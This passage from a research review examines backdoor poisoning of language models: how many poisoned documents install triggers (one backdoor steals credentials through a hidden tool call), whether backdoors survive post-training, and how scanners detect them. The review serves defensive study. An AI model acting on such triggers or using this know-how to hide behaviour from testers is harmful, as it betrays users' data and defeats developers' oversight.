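The first exponent applies when the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, and the second when data are plentiful relative to parameters. With $q = 4$, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 reduces the harm by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

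In this theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples does less harm as the data grow. This is compatible with a backdoor needing a constant number of documents, because the poison's effect on ordinary text could vanish while its effect on text with the trigger stays the same. The link to language models is tentative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cutoff, but they call the assumption behind this a modelling hypothesis.

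Neither theory derives a constant count, but there is an informal reason to expect a nearly constant one. Clean documents hardly ever contain an unusual trigger, so adding more of them gives the model almost no examples in which the trigger leads to normal text. They can weaken the trigger's association with the poisoned behavior only indirectly, by changing parameters that the association depends on. This reasoning is weaker for a trigger that is common in ordinary documents, because clean data would then include many examples of the trigger followed by normal text.

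### A hidden tool call

The gibberish experiment used a rare string and an easily recognised response. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder backdoor. They fine-tuned a model that carries out software tasks by calling tools, such as programs that run commands. When the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the model was meant to do the user's task as usual but also make a hidden call that would send the user's credentials to the attacker. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, so the study provides little evidence about planting documents on the web, but it directly tests whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters.

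Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often did. Grouping the runs by the poisoned share of the data showed no steady trend.

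This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. It is therefore weaker evidence that a larger clean dataset gives no protection.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Such a threshold is a range in which success becomes more likely, and the runs that acquired the backdoor could not be identified from training loss alone.

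The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. Among models with the backdoor installed that were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 made the malicious call on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The model learned from clean examples when not to make the call, which helped tie the call to the trigger. In pretraining, clean examples would almost always outnumber poisoned ones, since an outsider could plant only a tiny fraction of the data.

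### Do harder behaviours need more poison?

A hidden tool call took about 1,000 poisoned examples, while switching to German took fewer than 100. More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples, although the other results make the comparison less clear.

| Study | Kind of training | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining from scratch | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
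| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining, fully poisoned batches | Switching to German | About 4,100 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model | Hidden tool call | About 1,000, none below 750 |

Training a model to switch to German took between 50 and several thousand examples, depending on the model and training method. That range is wider than the gap between the two fine-tuning studies, which also differed in their models, training settings and definitions of success. They used different triggers too, and recognising a particular year among other years is probably harder than recognising a string that appears nowhere else.

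In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) isolated the effect of trigger difficulty by using the same sentence as the response throughout. In one experiment, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were trained to produce that sentence only when the input contained every string in a set of one to ten strings. The clean examples included inputs with only some of the strings. Larger sets required more training examples to bring the error down to 5%.

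A second experiment used lists of 16 numbers. With the easier rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was above a certain value. Models trained with 10 triggered examples classified new lists with about 50% accuracy, which is chance, and those trained with 10,000 reached 86% to 94%. The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Even with 10,000 triggered examples, the models stayed at chance on new lists. They classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

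Kaneko also proves a general result behind this. When the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and needs at least as many examples as it takes to learn the rule. This supports the idea that harder *triggers* need more poison, but it doesn't show whether harder responses do too. The experiments also used fine-tuning, not pretraining.

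The nearest evidence from pretraining comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried to make an agent run an attacker's command. In one run they planted 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, among 100 billion tokens. After post-training, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. With 200 times as much poison, it worked on 20%.

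This fits the idea that harder behaviour needs more poison, but the comparison has problems. The 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 in total, which is not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the amount of poisoned text matters more. The figures also come from single runs. They describe the finished agent, so they combine how well the model learned the backdoor with how much of it survived later training.

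### How far the number 250 reaches

Anthropic's summary of the pretraining study limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

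The pretraining experiments used gibberish and language switching as backdoor behaviours partly for practical reasons. A model that has only been pretrained will often continue a harmful request, so a backdoor that removes refusals can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse. Testing one would have meant post-training every model. The pretraining experiments therefore don't show how many poisoned documents it takes to install the behaviours that would worry a developer most.

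The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nothing in the trend suggests that 250 documents would stop working at some larger size. Larger models could behave differently, and some use designs the study didn't test, such as mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Still, the evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of documents is much stronger than the evidence that it needs a fixed share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data. If an attack needed that share, the 13-billion-parameter model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

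The researchers also did not put their gibberish models through post-training, the step that turns a pretrained model into a product. On Pythia they tried only a small simulation of it, training the model to answer German questions in English, which brought the language-switching backdoor's success rate close to zero.

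## Whether a trigger survives later training

Most people use a language model only after its developer has trained it further, on data that outsiders usually can't tamper with. A backdoor planted during pretraining therefore affects them only if it survives this later training. A small simulation by Souly and colleagues suggests that it might not, but larger experiments have had conflicting results.

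Post-training combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers to example requests. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. The score comes from a second model that imitates human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a command worked.

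### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor alone

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write supervised fine-tuning as a search for the model $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of training examples, $x$ is a request and $y$ is the example answer. The attacker cares about $\pi(y \mid x \oplus t)$, the model's answers to requests that contain the trigger $t$. If no request in $D$ contains the trigger, that quantity appears nowhere in the formula. Two models that answer every clean request identically have the same loss, even if one of them has a backdoor.

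Reinforcement learning has the same blind spot. In the version that Sanderson and colleagues use, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the score, and the KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The model learns only from answers it writes during training, so a low score can discourage the target behaviour only if the model produces it then.

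A backdoor still isn't guaranteed to survive, because the same parameters produce both clean and triggered answers, and an update meant for one can disturb the other. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a finding by Lasnier and colleagues about models with a language-switching backdoor. The attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode which language to write in. This kind of backdoor uses components the model needs anyway, which may be why ordinary training doesn't remove it.

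The overlap could also work against the attacker, because training that changes how the model chooses its language might disable the backdoor too. Souly and colleagues' simulation used this kind of training.

### Four attacks taken through post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to trace the effects of pretraining poison through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on clean data.

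Three of the attacks were backdoors, each meant to make the model do one of the following when the trigger was present: write gibberish, repeat its own prompt (which might contain private instructions), or comply with a harmful request. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, used no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or get a fact wrong, for every user who asked.

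The gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost intact. Up to 100% of responses to triggered prompts were still gibberish, defined as text with a perplexity above 100 when measured with a separate model.

The measure of prompt leaking was how much of the prompt the model repeated in the worst of ten responses. Clean models also leak their prompts if a user asks in the right way, so the fair baseline is a clean model given a hand-written request of that kind. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than this baseline, while the smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less.

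The jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote it, but they couldn't measure how well the models had learned it before that training. The trigger still often caused incoherent responses, and the researchers suspect that their models, which had received about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. It is therefore unclear whether post-training removed the backdoor or the models never learned it properly.

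They also reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack by factors of ten. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents fall between these last two amounts, so even for gibberish it is unknown whether a backdoor installed with so little poison would survive.

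Belief manipulation also persisted, for both products and facts. Graf and colleagues' product claims lost most of their effect in post-training, but their largest model was much smaller, and the planted text and test questions were different. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining documents about AI behaviour still influenced models after post-training, and that further harmless fine-tuning didn't undo the effect. Results like these make it plausible that pretraining has lasting effects, but they aren't evidence about triggers. An influence that acts on every relevant answer gives later training many more chances than a trigger does to change it, or to preserve it if nobody objects to the answers.

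### Agents that run a command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive a longer sequence of training. They built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, and each agent was meant to issue a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger was present. They started from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and poisoned only the pretraining data. Post-training used roughly 150,000 supervised examples, about half of them terminal tasks, then 9,369 preference pairs and finally reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

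The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, without the attacker inserting it. The table gives results for the finished agents when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 samples | Range over three runs | Single samples that hit |
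|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Naturally occurring | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Naturally occurring | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Naturally occurring | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

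The headline figures count a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appears in at least one of 32 answers to it. Hu and colleagues defend this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging an attacker's chances over a long period, but it makes a weak backdoor look much stronger than it would in any one conversation. A single request containing the rare string would have set off the command in the 4-billion-parameter agent less than 2% of the time.

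The two measures together also reveal something about where the hits fall. In the strongest of the three rare-string runs, 3.96% of single answers contained the command. If every prompt had carried that same risk, the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

The actual share was 20%. The backdoor was therefore fairly active on a minority of prompts, where about one answer in five contained the command, and inactive on most of the others.

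Comparing the two triggers is difficult because the test prompts also differed. The naturally occurring trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the attacker's would fit. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed requests that resembled set-up work. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes from the tasks rather than the trigger. The naturally occurring trigger did generalise well. After supervised fine-tuning, it worked on 92.0% of prompts with variants absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of prompts with variants included in it.

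Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed nearly the same, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the conversational format of the test. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have measured a much lower success rate.

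### Stated facts and demonstrated responses

The attack's final success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents conveyed the association between trigger and command. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents showed an assistant responding to the trigger as the attacker wanted, while others stated the association as if it were a fact. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the demonstrations gave a final success rate of 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare string, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for the statements.

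The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean examples of good responses can easily overwrite, while a statement teaches something more like a belief. Clean post-training teaches the model how to use its tools but never contradicts the belief, so the model can still act on it in a setting the poisoned documents didn't describe.

The hypothesis fits the results and draws on earlier work in which documents that only stated a fact changed how a model later behaved. But the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the demonstrations and statements also differed in format, and the demonstrations' conversational formats didn't match the finished agent's. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on demonstrations had success rates of about zero, which could mean that they hadn't learned the behaviour or that they couldn't yet show it. The rate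 then stayed between 3.2% and 3.8% throughout post-training, so these results don't show that clean training erased a strong backdoor learned from demonstrations. The backdoor may never have carried over to the new format.

Zhang and colleagues' results also limit the hypothesis, because their gibberish backdoor survived later training even though its poison consisted of demonstrations. Perhaps gibberish output carries over to new formats more easily than an exact command does.

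### What happens with less poison

Poisoning 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' data would take about half a million documents. In their run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, they used the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string and the stated association. That run ended with the 1.4% success rate mentioned earlier.

With the trigger, the command appeared in only 0.07% of individual answers, or about 22 of 32,000. In another single run with 20 times as much poison, it appeared for a smaller share of prompts, 0.8%, so neither run gives a reliable estimate. The command never appeared in answers to the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived.

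In five further runs with 250 documents, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, the finished agents never issued the command. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because the 250 documents here were shorter, with about an eighth as many tokens in total as theirs, and the behaviour was more specific than the one they tested.

In runs with 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but on only 0.6% for the smaller model and 0.8% for the larger one. The amount of clean text differed between models, and each result comes from a single run. The three runs at 0.1% differed widely from one another, so chance could explain much of this pattern. Still, the steady rise with model size in the main experiment may not hold at lower doses.

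### Evidence that later training removes backdoors

Souly and colleagues tested persistence in several ways besides the simulation. They first trained Pythia until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how the poison had been mixed into earlier batches, though the relationship wasn't simple. In one run, the rate fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 updates.

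In a related test, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original training and finished the run on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. Going from 10 updates to 100 therefore lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further batch of clean text lowers it less than the one before. The remaining run was only about 1,000 updates long, so it's unknown whether the same curve would hold for a hundred times as many.

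An outsider's poisoned documents would usually be scattered through pretraining, with some arriving near the end. New poison would keep refreshing the association, so slow decay during pretraining is less of an obstacle to the attack. Whether the trigger survives then depends mainly on the training after pretraining.

Here Souly and colleagues found that backdoors weakened much faster. They took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the language-switching backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, though not to zero. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, harmless examples alone reduced the rate to nearly zero, but only after about 100,000 of them. Examples that oppose the target behaviour may weaken a backdoor far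 more than unrelated ones do, which would explain the difference, but the models and behaviours also differed, so this isn't a clean test. The team also points out that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small number of parameters, which might make a backdoor easier to remove.

In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues examined preference training by first planting a backdoor in four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning. The trigger was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave it a success rate above 90%. They then applied clean preference training to some models and clean reinforcement learning, with a score based on human preferences, to others. Both methods brought the success rate close to zero at every model size.

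Sanderson and colleagues argue that this later training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their main evidence is that attacks can work well when they also poison the later stage. With reinforcement learning, poisoning only the later data had almost no effect, but poisoning both stages succeeded on the larger models. However, the original backdoor was still active in those runs when the later poison was introduced, so the later poison may have maintained the backdoor rather than revived it.

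In a more direct test of revival, one of their own experiments put clean preference training between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning. This time the later poison could not bring the backdoor back. The clean training seems to have removed the backdoor rather than deactivated it, or at least suppressed it too deeply for this attack to reverse.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

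Much of the belief that backdoors resist safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. Other models repeated a hostile sentence whenever a fixed string appeared. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training against it) did not reliably remove the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar but incorrect inputs were less likely to expose the backdoor.

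Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, to test whether safety training would remove a harmful policy that a model already had. An outsider who plants web pages has a harder task, because the model must first learn the policy from a tiny part of its pretraining data and then keep it through safety training. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and contrasted their own failed jailbreak with Hubinger and colleagues' result.

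Later researchers had trouble even with the original task. A replication published on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used the hostile-sentence version with Llama models of two sizes. The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary requests, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates, was either Adam or the newer SOAP.

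| Model | Answers written after private reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

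*Sleeper Agents* reported that the reasoning step made backdoors more robust, but the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller models. To remove the backdoors, the team had to use higher learning rates than usual, which noticeably damaged the models' other abilities.

Training the model to answer like a pirate probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style applied to everything the model wrote, including its answers to triggered prompts. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. Some backdoors disappeared early in a fine-tuning run and returned later in the same run. A trigger success rate of zero at one moment is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the association.

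*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusual kind of later training. The researchers took agents with 8 billion parameters that already had a backdoor and trained a second, known backdoor into them. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 19% the old trigger now set off the new behaviour, in 10% the old backdoor partly survived, and in 15% it survived in full. Training the known backdoor away then eliminated nearly all the survivors. Yet in a model that now behaved normally, an analysis of the intermediate layers still found traces of the original trigger, so a model can evidently recognise a trigger without acting on it. The 56% can't be used as an estimate for clean post-training, which wouldn't add a second backdoor.

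### Why the results disagree

In these studies, whether a backdoor survived is more closely related to the amount of training on it than to the stage at which the poison was added. Some pretraining backdoors lasted and some did not, and the same is true of backdoors from fine-tuning.

| Study | Poisoned stage | Training that installed the backdoor | Outcome after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
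| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 100 million poisoned tokens | Gibberish and prompt leaking persisted, the jailbreak did not |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 100 million poisoned tokens | Persisted, strongly or weakly depending on the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 500,000 poisoned tokens | Barely detectable |
| Sleeper Agents replication | Fine-tuning | 37 to 181 million tokens, clean and triggered | Mixed |
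| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 90 or 180 poisoned examples | Below 30% after about 100 opposing examples |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 20 to 180 poisoned examples | Near zero |

The replication also found that longer training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove. If this holds for pretraining, making a backdoor last takes more documents than installing one, and the figure of 250 documents applies only to installation.

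Dose can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak failed with as much poison as their gibberish attack. The behaviour the backdoor installs also matters. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it works directly against a backdoor that makes the model comply. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data also worked against the backdoor in this way. Ordinary post-training contains little that bears on an odd string followed by gibberish. Hu and colleagues' agents don't fit this explanation well, since half of their supervised data showed correct behaviour on terminal tasks and the backdoor survived anyway. Their idea that post-training leaves a stated belief uncorrected would explain the exception, if further experiments confirm it.

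The evidence that larger models retain backdoors longer is weaker than some of the papers imply. *Sleeper Agents* found more persistence in larger models, but it compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, backdoor success rose steeply with size, but larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place rather than retained it longer. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trend with size only for prompt leaking. The replication's most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors vanished at every size they tried. Apart from *Sleeper Agents* and the GPT-3.5 tests, where the sizes are not public, only the replication went beyond 8 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger and go through much heavier post-training. They are often also trained on high-quality text between pretraining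 and post-training, a stage Hu and colleagues did not include.

Some of the disagreement may only reflect different measures of persistence. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model. Hu and colleagues count one hit in 32 tries as a success, while Sanderson and colleagues report the share of 250 triggered prompts that get a harmful answer. If Sanderson and colleagues had tested Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare string, taking one answer per prompt, they would have expected four or five hits at a rate of 1.8%, and would probably have described the backdoor's effect as close to zero. For the agent with 2,500 poisoned documents, they would have expected no hits.

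## Why tests of a finished model miss a trigger, and what detectors find

If a trigger survives post-training, the people who deploy the finished model have to find it. Most of them didn't train the model and rarely have its training data. They have either a copy of its parameters or only an online service that answers their prompts.

### Normal scores on normal inputs

Hu and colleagues ran standard tests on the models they had poisoned to issue an attacker's command. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on clean data. The gap was also less than one percentage point at the smaller sizes.

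The finished agents looked normal too. On terminal tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents got the start of the command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. A buyer choosing by the first figure would have picked a poisoned agent, though these differences are probably not meaningful because the clean agent came from a single training run.

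Hu and colleagues also searched the answers to ordinary prompts for the attacker's command. It never appeared in answers to a standard set of terminal tasks. In trigger-free versions of the tasks used to test the rare-string attack, it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. A tester who read every command might notice it, but an automatic test would just record another wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a much cruder backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish. Without the trigger, their poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean models did. The comparison is narrow because it relies on perplexity, which measures little beyond how predictable text is.

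Some poisoned models do score worse on clean inputs, as the clustering model for dog breeds did. But to notice the drop, a deployer has to know what the same model would have scored without the poison, and nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can find that out.

### Finding a trigger by luck

A behavioural test normally exposes a backdoor only if the trigger is in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million contains it. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the same traffic, the chance of including at least one with the trigger is

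$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30 million prompts. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would meanwhile encounter the trigger about ten times daily.

Even a test that includes the trigger may miss the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' study, the rare string triggered the command in only 1.8% of single answers from the largest agent. At that rate, the chance that the 10,000 prompts would expose the backdoor falls to about one in 56,000.

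Trying every possible trigger is no better. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ strings of three tokens. At a million strings per second, testing them all would take almost 32 years, and each extra token would multiply that by 100,000.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists possible triggers other than fixed strings, including dates, topics, the names of connected tools, the contents of a retrieved web page, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these exist only in the software around the model, so a model could pass every test in a chat window and still react to a trigger in a company's own system.

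### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner uses this memorized data to narrow the search for a trigger, and it needs only the model's files.

The scanner first gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it. The model then writes both a message and an answer, which often closely match an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Software then groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur most often in the largest group.

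The scanner cuts these fragments into short candidate strings and ranks them by how much each one acts like a trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a small set of ordinary prompts $P$, the score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \Big[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \Big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate inside the network. In backdoored models this was unusually low, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the question.

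The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is about 5.3 when 200 tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain, so it drops sharply when a trigger makes the model repeat a fixed sentence. The divergence term, $L_{\text{div}}$, is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and compares the model's answers with its usual ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. It also found working triggers in five out of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. When it failed, either the trigger was missing from the extracted fragments or it didn't rank among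 the ten best candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Models often respond to part of a trigger, which makes the search easier. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed a much closer match, and the researchers found no clear relationship between this and model size. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the original.

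According to the paper, the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That holds for the search, but the verdict depends partly on such knowledge, because the last step used one scoring rule for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A hidden tool call would presumably need a third rule.

The bigger question for poisoned pretraining is whether the model will repeat the poisoned text. All the test models learned their backdoors in supervised fine-tuning, from examples in the same conversational format that the scanner prompts them to continue. Nobody has shown that a model would also repeat 250 web documents seen among 260 billion tokens. A model may not repeat even the poisoned examples from fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked one of their own backdoored models and found only weak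 evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples.

### Comparing activations with a second model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on memorisation, but it requires a second, publicly available model that the tester believes is clean. The tester runs the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The tester then fine-tunes the second model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's.

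The adjusted model, called the reference, now imitates the suspect on ordinary input but has had no chance to learn the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The tester runs both models on a new set of prompts and looks for disagreement:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \frac{\langle h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x) \rangle}{\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\| \, \|h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\|} \right)$$

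Here $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so a layer adds nothing to the score if its activations point the same way in both models.

The tester doesn't have to use the exact trigger, because prompts close to it in meaning also score high. Messages expressing obsession with a particular series of novels triggered one of the test backdoors. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects, and the group that merely mentioned the series scored highest.

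The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other people. A ranking score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. These figures are approximate, since a language model judged which groups were relevant, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

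The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. It also only ranks groups, and some group will top the list for every model, so the tester has to decide whether that group looks sinister or just unusual.

### Reading the changes in the weights

Other methods look directly at what fine-tuning changed. In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, described one that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts each of a trusted model's matrices of weights (parameters) from the suspect's, which leaves a difference $\Delta W$. For each token in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly the difference acts on that token:

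$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|M_\ell|} \sum_{m \in M_\ell} \left\| \Delta W_\ell^{m}\, x_\ell[k] \right\|, \qquad z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

In the first formula, $x_\ell[k]$ is the input that token $k$ normally produces at layer $\ell$ of the original model, and $M_\ell$ is a group of matrices applied to this input. The raw score $\sigma$ is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

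The second formula corrects for this by comparing the suspect model with a set of clean fine-tuned models, whose scores for token $k$ have mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$. If a token's mean score is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 2.6 gives a $z$ of 6. For a token with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 5.0 gives a $z$ of only 0.2.

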